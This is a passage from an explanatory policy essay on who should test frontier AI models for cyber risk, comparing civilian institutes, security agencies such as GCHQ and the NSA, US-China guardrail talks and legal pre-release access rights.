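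Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details or timetable. At the summit he had also promised to oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far they have agreed to talk, but neither government has published a definition of an incident or named the office that would receive calls about one.

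### Does the tester need to be a security agency?

The British institute's work on Mythos and Astra is good evidence that a civilian body can run demanding cyber tests. The institute had help from people who know how real intruders work, but it did not need an intelligence chief to interpret the results. The NSA may be indispensable only for tests against classified systems, as the NNSA is for nuclear secrets.

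One argument for a security agency is that GCHQ might well have kept its access in September. It has shared intelligence with the NSA and its predecessors since the 1940s, and American officials trust it with far more sensitive things than a chatbot. But GCHQ would probably have kept the findings secret, so companies and hospitals outside government would have learned little from them.

China's example shows that formal civilian control is a weak safeguard. A civilian agency regulates the companies, but they can hardly refuse the spy agencies anything. An independent tester needs courts that will protect the tester and the developer from an official who wants a different result.

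Britain's main weakness is that its testers can examine a model only if the developer invites them, and putting GCHQ in charge would not give them a legal right to access. The EU has such a right but can use it only after release. A country that wanted reliable testing could set up a civilian laboratory like Britain's and legally require developers to give it access before release. The United States is best placed to do this because the leading companies are within its jurisdiction and could not avoid the requirement by leaving the market, as they could abroad.
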